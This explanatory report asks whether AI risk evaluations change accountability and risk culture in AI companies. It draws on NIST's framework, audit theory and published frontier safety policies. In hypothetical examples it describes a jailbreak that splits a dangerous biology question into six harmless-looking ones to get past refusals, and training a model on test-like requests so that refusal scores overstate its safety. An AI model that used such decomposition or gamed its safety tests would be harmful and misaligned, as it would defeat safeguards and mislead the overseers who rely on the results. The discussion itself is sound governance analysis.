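# Do risk evaluations change accountability and risk culture in organisations that build AI?

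## What do evaluation, accountability and risk culture mean in an AI company?

Companies that build AI systems check them for risks before and after release. They test whether a model can write working cyberattacks or guide an amateur through a dangerous laboratory procedure, and they report on how likely serious harm is. Some let outsiders look at this work. The obvious purpose is to find out whether a particular system is safe enough to release. Many people in AI governance also hope that regular evaluation will change the companies themselves, so that everyone knows who answers for a risky decision and staff treat looking for risks as part of their job.

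The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and guidance, released its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. The framework is a voluntary guide for any organisation that designs, builds or uses AI. More than 240 organisations contributed to it over 18 months, by NIST's count. *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023), a short chapter of the framework, lists nine benefits that NIST expects users to get. These include "policies, processes, practices, and procedures" for improving accountability for AI risks, and an "enhanced organizational culture" that gives priority to finding and managing those risks.

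NIST offers no evidence in that chapter that either benefit occurs. It leaves measuring the framework's effectiveness to future work and encourages users to check for themselves whether they have become better at managing risk. In July 2026, three and a half years after the framework's release, NIST's roadmap still listed that measurement as planned work.

NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to the notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). None of these deletions targets the parts on accountability or culture. In February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations asked the Commerce Department to keep the core structure, as reported in ABA Banking Journal's *ABA,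 associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026). The revision was still in progress in August. In October NIST published a separate draft on technology risk in large organisations, announced in *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), with updated passages on risk culture. This draft adds guidance for organisations but does not measure the AI framework's effects. As of December 2026, the claim is therefore best treated as an expectation.

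The expectation also covers much more than testing. In *AI RMF Core* (2023), NIST divides the framework into four functions. Govern sets up policies, roles and culture; Map works out what a system is for and whom it could hurt; Measure tests it; Manage acts on the results. Evaluation sits mostly in Measure, where NIST wants tests before deployment and regularly afterwards, involving independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system. Accountability and culture are categories of Govern (Govern 2 and Govern 4). NIST traces culture first to senior leadership, which "sets the tone", and to the structures and teams that leadership puts in place. Similarly, Schwartz (2024), *Informing an Artificial Intelligence risk aware culture*, describes the framework as intended to drive culture change rather than to serve as a checklist. Because the framework covers so much, it is hard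 to test whether evaluation itself changes culture. If a company adopted all four functions and its culture improved, it would be unclear how much the testing had contributed, if anything.

### Three kinds of evaluation

A risk evaluation, in the broad sense, is any structured check of an AI system's risks or of how a company manages them. (International risk management standards use the term more narrowly. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, set out five stages: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Evaluation there is only the step at which an organisation compares a risk with criteria it fixed earlier and decides whether to accept it.)

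The different kinds are easier to see in an imaginary company that has trained a new model and worries that the model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus.

An AI company might begin with a model evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Suppose it recruits 200 volunteers without biology training, gives 100 the model and the other 100 only a search engine, and sets everyone a harmless task that needs similar skills to a dangerous one. If 10 people succeed without the model and 30 succeed with it, the difference is the model's "uplift". Methods for this kind of test are still unsettled, and NIST opened *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for public comment only on 24 November 2026. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI, according to Biometric Update's *NIST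 sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. An August draft from NIST, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), has a wider scope and gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

Twenty extra successes among 100 volunteers are not yet a risk. The company still has to judge how many people would try such a thing, how many would get past the model's refusals and the monitoring of accounts, and how much harm one success would do. That judgement, usually written up as a report, is a risk assessment. NIST publishes a Playbook of suggested actions alongside the framework, and its chapter *Govern* gives the typical recipe:

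$$\text{risk} \approx \text{impact} \times \text{likelihood}$$

The company then places the score on a scale, which may be as simple as red, amber and green. For a catastrophe that has never happened, both factors are largely expert opinion, so two careful teams could start from the same test result and choose different colours.

An audit is a check against stated criteria by people independent of the work. The auditor at the imaginary company checks whether the trial had as many volunteers as company policy requires, whether it finished before the release decision, and whether the executive who approved the release had the report at the time. She does not need to rerun the trial. The audit is internal if the company employs her and external if it doesn't. Its result is only as good as the criteria, so a company can pass an audit against a weak policy that it wrote itself.

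For frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, many of those criteria come from a frontier safety framework, the developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. These policies typically set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt. The imaginary company might promise not to release any model that triples an amateur's chance of success until it has added safeguards against misuse. Its trial result, 30 against 10, would meet that threshold exactly.

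A threshold like this is convenient because the company can test against it directly. But it is a stand-in for risk, since it covers what the model can do and leaves out most of what a risk assessment adds. Ziosi and colleagues warn more generally that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often fit badly with established risk management and may undermine it, and that most AI-specific standards predate these models. Their survey leaves out recording, reporting, communication and monitoring to keep its scope manageable. These activities are the closest to accountability, so the survey's long list of open problems omits much of what NIST's claim covers.

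### Accountability

The political scientist Mark Bovens proposed in 2007 that a person is accountable when they have to explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can question them and pass judgement, and when they may face consequences. This is stricter than the common use of "accountable" to mean "responsible" or just "open". For a company deciding whether to release a model, accountability in this sense requires a named decision-maker, a duty to explain the decision, a body that can question it, and possible consequences.

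If any of them is missing, a company can still look accountable from outside. If no one person approved the release, everyone can later blame a committee. If the company publishes a 200-page risk report but nobody has standing to ask a follow-up question, it has been transparent but not accountable. If a board committee asks excellent questions, gets poor answers and the release goes ahead without consequences for anyone, the executives learn that they can ignore the committee.

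NIST covers the first three parts reasonably well. Govern 2 includes documented roles and lines of communication, and executive leadership that takes responsibility for decisions about risk. In the Playbook, NIST suggests that organisations record who is ultimately responsible for a system's decisions and whether that person knows its limits. In its guidance on retiring old systems, it also asks whether the person who receives a concern has the authority to limit or stop the system. For the questioning body, NIST suggests separating the managers of testing from the managers of development. It describes testers reporting through risk management or directly to executives, so that others cannot easily bypass them. It also recommends "effective challenge", a practice from bank supervision in which experts question important design decisions and have enough authority and stature to change them.

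The Playbook covers consequences, the fourth part of accountability, only thinly. None of its suggested actions for Govern 2 and Govern 4 deals with what should happen to an executive who approves a system despite a bad result. This is unsurprising, since the Playbook is voluntary and its users may choose which categories to apply. Consequences therefore have to come from the company's own rules, its board, its customers, a court or a regulator.

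An accountability procedure is a written rule for who decides about a risk, who must be told, who checks, and what happens if someone breaks the rule. A company can write one quickly, but having the rule doesn't guarantee that anyone will be held accountable.

### Risk culture, safety culture and safety climate

Risk culture is the shared habits and beliefs that determine how people in an organisation notice, discuss and act on risks. Suppose that on the evening before the launch, a tester at the imaginary company notices a labelling error and realises that 45 volunteers succeeded with the model, not 30. The report has already gone to the executives, and no rule covers the situation. The company's risk culture determines whether she tells someone that night or decides it can wait, and whether her manager thanks her or sighs.

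Risk culture is usually called safety culture when the risk is of accidents. The term comes from the aftermath of the Chernobyl reactor explosion of April 1986. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advised the International Atomic Energy Agency, used it that year in its first report on the accident. In 1991 the group defined it roughly as the characteristics and attitudes of a nuclear organisation and its people that give safety the attention its importance deserves, as an overriding priority. The group distinguished two necessary parts of a safety culture, the framework that management must provide and the attitudes of staff in responding to it.

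The group then revised its account of the accident. Its first report had put much of the blame on operators who broke the rules. In 1992 it concluded that some of those acts had broken no rule in force at the time, and it gave far more weight to the reactor's design and to a weak safety culture in the bodies that designed, ran and regulated Soviet reactors. So people at Chernobyl could follow the written rules on some points and still do something dangerous. Rules can also fail when they are good but people ignore them.

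Safety climate is a narrower concept than culture and refers to what staff say, usually in a survey, about the priority their organisation gives to safety. The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced the measure in 1980 with a questionnaire for Israeli factory workers, and it has become the usual stand-in for culture because researchers can quantify it. The results can be misleading, because staff may give the answers they think management wants, and in a complacent company everyone may sincerely report that safety comes first. Researchers therefore also use interviews, observation and records of near misses.

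A policy document cannot stand in for culture, and NIST's framework is less help here than its stated aims suggest. Govern 4 is about teams "committed to a culture that considers and communicates AI risk", yet its first subcategory, on a safety-first mindset, concerns whether "policies and practices are in place" to foster one. Of the five actions the Playbook suggests for that subcategory, four begin with "Establish policies" and the fifth is to establish protections for whistleblowers. A company could complete all five without its engineers changing how they work. Sociologists of organisations call it decoupling when an organisation adopts a formal procedure, often because outsiders expect one, but its daily work doesn't change.

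### Changes on paper, in decisions and in behaviour

It follows that "evaluation changed the company" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A change on paper is a new policy, role, committee or reporting line. At the imaginary company, it would be a rule that no model ships until the head of safety has signed the uplift report. These changes are easy to find because companies publish them. Outside groups that score companies' safety frameworks mostly assess what is on paper.

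A change in decisions means that the company did something it would otherwise not have done, such as delaying a release, adding a safeguard, withholding a feature or stopping a training run. This is harder to establish. A month's delay after a bad test result may be due to a shortage of chips, and a launch that goes ahead on time may mean either that management ignored the test or that the test found nothing wrong. A dated record of the plan before the result, the result itself and what the company did next would help, preferably from someone with no stake in the matter.

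Behaviour has changed when people routinely act differently, including when no evaluation is due and a deadline is close. The tester reports her error that night, the next tester does the same, and the practice continues after the head of safety leaves. One brave employee or one dramatic pause is not enough to show such a change, since a company can make a good decision under public pressure and return to its old habits within weeks. The levels also need not develop in order, as a small team may have excellent habits and hardly any written policy.

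NIST's two expected benefits fall into different categories. The accountability benefit consists of established policies and procedures, which a company has to write when it adopts the framework, so that benefit follows almost by definition, at least on paper. The culture benefit is a claim about behaviour and could easily be false.

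## How could regular evaluation change accountability and culture?

Evaluation changes how a company behaves only if someone records the result, someone else reads it and decides what to do, and a team that would rather work on the next model fixes the problem. Any of these people can delay the fix without meaning to.

### From a finding to a changed procedure

Suppose that three weeks before launch, a tester at the imaginary company finds that the new model refuses to answer a dangerous question about growing viruses when she asks it outright, but answers when she splits it into six harmless-looking questions.

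She could find this because the company gave her time, a version of the model close to the one it planned to sell, and permission to go beyond a fixed list of questions. A test can also fail at the design stage, if the company measures the wrong thing. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), an article that applies lessons from industrial disasters to AI, gives an example from healthcare. (AUC is a common score for how well a model sorts cases.) Developers built a system to identify patients who needed extra care, and used past healthcare costs to measure how ill each patient was. Black patients in the US spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the system underestimated their needs. The developers had worried explicitly about bias, but they did not see that their measure hid it.

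The tester then writes a report. She has to describe what she did in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, how sure she is of her finding, and what could happen if the company launches anyway. Reports tend to fail without anyone noticing, for example when a manager moves the finding to an appendix or changes "worked in eight attempts out of ten" to "some residual risk" in the executive summary.

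A risk evaluation report needs a reader with the authority to stop the launch, preferably one person. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) advises against splitting ultimate responsibility for AI risk between several executives, because each of them then carries less of it. The person responsible also needs to hear about a problem before the company announces the launch date.

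The executive needs a standard for the go/no-go decision that the company set before anyone knew the result. Otherwise she and her colleagues will argue about the standard with the launch date in mind. Before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, a few engineers warned repeatedly that launching in temperatures below the rockets' design range raised the risk of failure. Managers at NASA and its contractor were under pressure to launch, and they went ahead despite the warnings.

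If she does delay the launch, the corrective action needs an owner, a deadline and some engineers' time. A company running late will be tempted to cut the time set aside for this work. Kroll and colleagues cite the USS Scorpion, a submarine lost in 1968 after the US Navy cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner.

Someone other than the engineer who wrote the fix then has to rerun the six questions and try new variations, since a filter that catches those six may miss others. It is an easy mistake to close the case when the engineer reports that the work is done, before anyone else has checked it.

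Finally, the company asks why its standard tests missed the problem and adds split questions to the tests for the next model. If it skips this step, the next tester will find the weakness again only by luck. A company can also make a procedure worse by revising it. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test that showed the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates, and responded by changing core assumptions in the risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and failed in the run that followed.

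By the end of this process, the file shows who knew about the problem, when they knew and what they did. This is the most direct way evaluation could increase accountability, because an executive who signed the release with the report attached cannot later claim that nobody told her. Even a complete file helps only if somebody then questions her. Kroll and colleagues use the term traceability for the ability to follow a system's behaviour back to a requirement or a decision. They note that software teams record every change to their code automatically but record the reasons for their decisions haphazardly, if at all.

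### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much the later steps matter. Suppose that a model has 100 serious hazards. Testers find 60% of them, and 80% of those findings reach someone able to stop a release. That person acts on 50% of the findings she receives, and engineers complete 70% of the actions she orders. The number of hazards the company corrects is then:

$$100 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 = 16.8$$

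So a company that finds most of its hazards corrects about 17 of them. The table shows the effect of raising one rate to 90% while the other three stay fixed.

| Rate raised to 90% | Hazards corrected |
|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| Share of hazards that testers find (from 60%) | 25 |
| Share of findings that reach a decision-maker (from 80%) | 19 |
| Share of received findings acted on (from 50%) | 30 |
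| Share of actions completed (from 70%) | 22 |

In this example, better testing helps a lot, but better decisions help more because the company is worst at deciding. Even perfect detection would only bring the total number of hazards corrected to 28. Of the 83 hazards that remain in the original case, testers never found 40, and the company failed to correct the 43 they did find. Kroll and colleagues report much the same about the disasters they review, in which people knew of the hazards beforehand but social, political or economic reasons kept them from acting.

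The assumption that the other rates stay fixed is a strong one. In the original case, the executive orders 24 corrective actions. If the company only has enough engineers for 24, then raising detection to 90% adds findings to the queue and the number corrected stays at about 17. (The example also counts all hazards as equally serious, and a sensible executive would use those 24 places for the worst.)

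The rates may also influence each other through culture. Testers who see half their findings lead to no action may stop passing on the less certain ones. If they then pass on 60% of findings instead of 80%, the company corrects about 13 hazards. But if the executive acts on 90% of the findings received and testers respond by passing on 95%, it corrects about 36, six more than in the table. So evaluation could plausibly improve or harm culture, depending on what management does with the results.

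### Who owns a risk, who challenges it and who audits

Companies in finance, aviation and many other industries divide this work according to the three lines model. The first line is the people who build and sell the product, and they are responsible for its risks. The second line is risk managers and compliance staff, who support the first line and challenge its judgements. The third line is internal auditors, who assess the work of the other two and report to the board of directors so that they don't depend on the managers they are checking.

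Schuett described how this could work in an AI company. Research leads or product managers would be responsible for the risks of their projects, and an executive such as the chief technology officer would have ultimate responsibility. A chief risk officer would be responsible for the risk management process. Internal auditors would examine whether that process works and could bring in an outside team to attack the model. In the case of the six questions, the research lead would be responsible for the fix, a risk manager would ask whether anyone had tried more than six, and an auditor might check a month later whether the fix existed.

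According to Schuett, the model could expose risks that two teams each believe the other is handling, and practices that look good on paper but don't work. It would also give directors an ally inside the company. This last benefit seems important because non-executive directors work part-time and learn most of what they know about the company from the executives they are supposed to oversee.

In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those familiar with the model said that their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said the same. But when Schuett looked in 2022 for high-quality studies of whether the model helps organisations meet their risk objectives, he found none. He found only fairly limited evidence about internal audit. One survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies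 in Germany compared audited with unaudited units of the same company, and found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. They might have perceived this even if audits mostly reassured them and did little to reduce risk. Other studies link internal audit to stronger internal controls and to better detection and prevention of fraud, but this doesn't show that it helps prevent catastrophes.

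Schuett leaves open whether the model works. He treats past scandals at companies that used it as weak evidence against it, since those companies may have implemented it badly, and its popularity as weak evidence in its favour, since companies may just be copying each other. He suggests that good studies are missing partly because every company implements the model differently (an explanation he credits to the language model GPT-3 in a footnote) and partly because nobody can run randomised trials on organisations. Some governments have chosen workplaces for inspection at random, so such trials are possible for inspections, but he is probably right that they are not possible for a whole management structure.

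Critics have also identified specific ways the model fails, most of which would apply to AI companies. First-line managers gain more from profits than from caution. Risk managers may be too close to the people they should challenge, know less about the technology, and see only what the first line chooses to show them. When three groups are responsible for the same risk, each may be less careful because it relies on the other two.

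When Schuett wrote his review, neither the big technology companies nor the smaller AI research labs appeared to have adopted the model, although the big companies did have internal auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) described independent checking in frontier AI as still largely confined to narrow technical domains. A board would learn something about the AI model from such narrow checks, but little about whether the executive had the test report when she approved the release.

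### How repetition could change habits

A single evaluation can lead to a correction without changing the culture. Repeated evaluation may do more, mainly because habits come from practice. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, Reason (1997) argued that organisational cultures come mainly from shared practices, whereas national cultures arise largely from shared values. If he was right, a company can change what its engineers do every week without first persuading them to care more about risk, and their attitudes may follow.

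Routine testing matters partly because it lets people ask for a test result without seeming to accuse anyone, as they would if the company tested only suspicious projects. When a company tests every model, its launch plans already include, say, three weeks for testing, and new staff learn that this is how the company releases models.

In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), the accounting scholar Michael Power describes in more detail how this could happen. He starts from the audit trail, the sequence of records that leads from a tick on a form to a summary report. He proposes that people who repeatedly produce such records come to treat them as facts about their work, and eventually want to produce more. The paper doesn't test this theory, but the theory predicts when habits should form quickly. Airline pilots accept their take-off checklist because pilots usually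 design it and each tick is part of getting the aircraft ready. Staff resist records that have nothing to do with their existing work, and may fill in the form without doing what it describes. The standing of the people in charge also matters. Power's example of low standing is a diversity officer whose job amounts to one half-day training session a year, and whose only records may be the attendance certificates.

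Regular evaluation also gives staff a shared vocabulary. A junior tester can tell a vice-president that a model is over the threshold without arguing from scratch about how much danger is too much. Kroll and colleagues cite research which found that team training can improve safety substantially when it gives people a common understanding of the system's state and helps them overcome barriers of hierarchy.

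Staff also learn from the consequences they see. If a bad result delays a launch and the tester is thanked, her colleagues see that it is safe to report bad results, which a policy alone could not show them. Kroll and colleagues find a precedent in site reliability engineering, the discipline that Google and other technology companies use to keep large online services running. Its main tool is the error budget, an amount of failure that leaders agree to tolerate in advance. A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If engineers have used up that budget, they hold back new features. Leaders can usually override the rule, but the culture deliberately makes this difficult and requires a written review afterwards. Engineers therefore don't have to argue every month that new features should wait when a service has failed too often.

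Consequences can also do harm, because a tester who expects to be punished for a labelling error has a reason not to report it. Organisations with strong safety records tend to investigate failures to improve the system, and avoid treating individual blame as the main remedy. This is compatible with accountability, which requires that someone may face consequences, as long as people face them for ignoring problems and not for reporting them. The same organisations spread safety duties widely while making it clear who decides.

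Companies can learn from near misses without waiting for an accident. If the tester found the split-question trick by chance on her last afternoon, the company was lucky, and it can ask what would have happened if she had missed it. Kroll and colleagues also recommend the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and lists the reasons. This gives people permission to criticise a colleague's plan when they normally would not. Few AI companies promise much of this in public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave 8 of 12 developers' frameworks 10% or less for risk culture.

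### Why the procedure might stay on paper

The oldest reason for doubt comes from sociology. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society expects them to. A company with a safety department and a risk committee looks modern and responsible, which brings it money and legitimacy even if the committee does nothing useful. But the rules that come with these structures are general and often get in the way of the actual work. Managers would lose the legitimacy if they admitted this, so they resort to decoupling, which means letting staff do the work informally and not looking too closely at the gap between the rules and the work.

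This account gives reason to doubt that evaluation will close the gap between the rules and the work. An honest inspection could expose that gap, so organisations under this kind of pressure make inspection ceremonial and count things that won't reveal it. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals record that they treated patients and try to ignore information on cure rates. An AI company could similarly report that it ran 40 evaluations before a launch and leave out how many changed anything. People can do this in good faith, and Meyer and Rowan stress that those involved often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well.

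They did not expect every organisation to do this to the same degree. Managers have to control the work closely when customers can easily judge the product, but success depends more on looking right when the output is hard to judge. Their examples of the second kind include research and development units. AI companies seem to belong in both groups. Customers find out within days whether a new model writes better code, but they can't see whether it has become less likely to help with a catastrophe. The same company is therefore likely to manage capability closely and to be tempted by ceremony in safety.

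If Power's audit-trail model is right, even a purely ceremonial evaluation gradually changes the people who produce its records. Companies also hire specialists to run the procedure, and these people build reporting systems, gain influence and press for more. Decoupling, the gap between formal procedure and actual work, should then shrink over the years. Meyer and Rowan themselves accepted that standards for judging an output can become clearer, which would leave less room for ceremony.

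Decoupling is most likely when outsiders reward a company for having a procedure but never see the results, and when engineers have no use for the records it creates. It is less likely if outsiders can compare the results with what the company did next, or if the test gives engineers information they already want. A procedure that has no effect on decisions at first could begin to influence them once competent staff run it, and could lose that influence when those staff leave.

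### Audits that produce comfort

Even if people change their habits, they may acquire the wrong ones. Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) describes how auditing in Britain and North America had spread rapidly since the early 1980s, from finance into medicine, teaching and the environment, and calls auditing a ritual of verification. As *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) summarises Power's argument, financial auditors do look for fraud, but their primary function is to produce comfort. An audit that finds all the paperwork in order might reassure an AI company's board even if none of the paperwork covers the model's most dangerous capability.

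Mökander notes that safety audits can become a box-ticking exercise, and that the resulting false sense of security can make accidents more likely. Fear of blame may make this worse. Power gives the example of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law that followed the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, which led companies and their advisers to document internal controls far beyond what the law formally required. A company under threat of punishment may therefore have an excellent audit trail because its staff want to protect themselves, and it is hard to distinguish from a company whose staff care about risk.

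There are good reasons not to apply the critique to auditing in general. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) acknowledges that critics found the original argument centred on the UK, lacking a mechanism and prone to "sample on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they show the effect in question. Collecting examples of harmful audits doesn't show how often audits do harm. By 2019 Power's own view was more balanced. He argued that an audit trail may distort a value such as safety, but can also make that value visible and workable in an organisation that would otherwise only talk about it. For example, a company that keeps no record of the problems its testers raise will find it hard to promote people for raising them.

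Mökander is more hopeful about audits. He says audits in safety engineering mainly aim to assess and improve an organisation's safety culture, and he thinks orderly, open procedures can build trust between parties whose interests conflict. But he adds that no audit is stronger than the institutions behind it, and that auditors often struggle to get evidence because they depend on the audited company's cooperation.

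An audit that only checks whether documents exist probably does little more than reassure people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors also examine whether a company's culture actively looks for hidden faults before they cause incidents. At the imaginary company, auditors would interview testers about the last problem they raised and compare their answers with the file. This would take longer than checking documents and require access that the company might not want to give.

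### Working to the test

People who know how they will be measured adjust their work to the measure. In AI development, they can do this almost directly, by training the model on material that resembles the test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the company has a list of 500 dangerous requests and the model refuses 80% of them. Engineers train it further on requests much like those on the list, and the figure rises to 99%. A tester then writes 500 new requests with the same aims in different words, and the model refuses 84%. The executives' chart shows 99%, although the model has become only slightly better at refusing dangerous requests in general.

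Companies sometimes cheat on tests outright, as Volkswagen did when it fitted diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test. But the engineers in this example may believe that they are improving safety, and to a small extent they are. Power's 2019 article cites a long line of similar criticism, much of it about public services, where staff began to serve the indicators instead of the public. Kroll and colleagues see a related mistake in AI companies, which treat a model's score on a safety benchmark as if it measured the safety of the whole system, including the users, the monitoring and the staff who respond when something goes wrong.

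Working to the test is harmless, or even useful, when doing well on the test is nearly the same as doing the job. A pilot who works to the take-off checklist is preparing the aircraft. Similarly, engineers use up an error budget through real failures of the live service, so the simplest way to protect it is to have fewer failures. A company can't wait for real failures to reveal dangerous capabilities, so it has to use tests that approximate them. It can keep some test questions secret from the engineers, change them often and have people outside the development team write them. It can also run unannounced exercises. Site reliability engineers sometimes break parts of a running system on purpose to see whether their colleagues notice and recover, and an AI company could test its monitoring for misuse in a similar way. When the questions are fixed and public, and pay or promotion depends on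 the score, it is safer to assume that the score overstates progress.

### Can a company install a culture?

Kroll and colleagues make a more basic objection, which also applies to good tests and honest audits. They warn against treating safety culture as something a company can install like an operating system, a comparison that comes from the sociologist Susan Silbey. In *Taming Prometheus*, Silbey (2009) distinguished three ideas of safety culture. The first is that it consists of attitudes that cause safe or unsafe behaviour, and the second is that it is an organisation that managers can engineer. Silbey found both inadequate and preferred a third, that culture emerges from what people do together and also shapes what they do, so nobody can fully design it or predict what it will become.

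The argument is that the same procedure can have different effects in different companies. One example is the advice to appoint an official critic for each launch. In experiments, a person assigned to play devil's advocate has had limited effect when the others knew the dissent was an exercise. A critic with no access to information, no protection from retaliation and no influence over the decision may create only the appearance of scrutiny. On this view, culture can make it acceptable for a junior employee to object, but the objection only works if the organisation has decided beforehand to accept a loss when someone objects.

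Kroll and colleagues apply this to NIST's framework. They see a danger that the search for risks becomes an empty ritual because the framework leaves so much to each user's interpretation. They also point out that there is little research on whether practices such as standard documentation for AI models improve safety.

Kroll and colleagues draw their lessons from disasters, which leaves out the many organisations that had a rushed culture but no catastrophe. Critics made the same complaint about *The Audit Society*. The best positive example they offer also partly undercuts the warning about installing culture. Site reliability engineers deliberately set out to change how their companies thought about failure and, according to Kroll and colleagues, had considerable success. Reason's claim about shared practices fits this case well.

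Like Reason, Kroll and colleagues expect practices to matter and doubt that a memo about values will do much. They disagree about how well a manager can predict the effects of a practice. Reason's view is more likely to be right where the practice is part of daily work, the people who do it helped to design it, and leaders have limited their own discretion. The warning from Kroll and colleagues applies more where a company adds a test or a critic without changing its incentives, because what it pays and promotes people for will then probably shape their habits more than the test does.

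Leaders also have more reason to commit to limits on some risks than on others. A company loses customers when its service goes down, so its executives can see why an error budget is useful. An executive who delays a model because it might help someone grow a virus faces the downsides of the delay immediately, and most of the people she protects will never be her customers. Kroll and colleagues argue that where safety conflicts with a company's interests in both the short and the long run, the commitment has to come from outside, for instance through regulation.

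## What must a company do with an evaluation result under its own policy and the law?

AI companies themselves wrote most of the rules about what happens after a bad test result. GovAI, an AI policy research centre, reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that these company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The laws require large developers to publish a framework or show it to a regulator, but they leave most of the content to the company. How much a result constrains an executive therefore depends mainly on the wording of her company's policy.

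### Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In-house experts assess the risks and write a draft, and colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans to develop or release models.

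Anthropic's board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterwards. The Trust is a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors. Both bodies receive the report and the internal comments, so they can see whether the executives dismissed a warning, but they normally have no vote on the decision.

Anthropic's policy does require both the board and the trust to approve the Risk Report explicitly if the company relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its own model adds little to dangers that other companies' models already pose. Suppose that in the imaginary company's virus trial, 10 of 100 amateurs succeed with a search engine, 28 with a rival's product and 30 with the new model. The new model adds 20 successes compared with the search engine but only 2 compared with the rival's product. If the executives go ahead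 mainly because the model adds only 2, they need both approvals. The extra check seems sensible because every company can make this argument at the same time, leaving none accountable for the 20 additional successes.

Anthropic promises to publish a risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model between two Risk Reports. The policy does not repeat the whole sequence of internal criticism and notice to the board for such a launch, but it makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for approving relevant release decisions. A tester who finds a serious weakness three weeks before launch would therefore depend a great deal on this one person.

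Under earlier versions of the policy, as GovAI describes them, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress.

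- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise depends on a test for biological weapons. For that risk, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, including filters that block dangerous requests. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. So a bad result in the virus trial should lead Anthropic to work on the filters, but no score would automatically stop the launch.

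In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short AI-written news item in Swedish. The consequences depend heavily on which part was activated. If Anthropic concluded that a model was highly capable, the promises to delay could apply, provided that the evidence about competitors also met the policy's conditions. An extra risk analysis of a single model would change much less.

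Outside review mostly happens after the decision. Anthropic must commission a review if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly. They must not have a financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's policy update page (2026), the trust has been able to request a review itself since April 2026, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

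A third party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. This check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so Anthropic could follow the procedures, make a bad decision and still pass.

Employees may be a better check on the substance, because at least 200 of them receive the full report and could object if the public version hid something important. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't work under that officer, and the board receives a summary every quarter. Since early 2026, Anthropic has also let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach.

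### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, based *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* on versions of both companies' frameworks from before February 2026. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so the routes may have changed.

At OpenAI, staff compiled test results into a Capabilities Report and planned protections into a Safeguards Report. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviewed both reports, judged how much risk would remain and recommended next steps. OpenAI's leadership then decided, and could do so without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee could demand reports and review decisions. Where necessary, the board could reverse a decision or order a different course.

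Google DeepMind's framework referred only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without specifying them, so an outsider could not tell which person or committee would be accountable for a release. It did contain some protocol for go/no-go decisions, since SaferAI gave every framework except those of xAI and Cohere at least half marks on that criterion.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, before February 2026 | Google DeepMind, before February 2026 |
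|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Colleagues, usually also trusted outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | Not named |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership | Not named |
| Who can overrule | Board and trust can withhold approval if marginal risk is central | Board | Not named |
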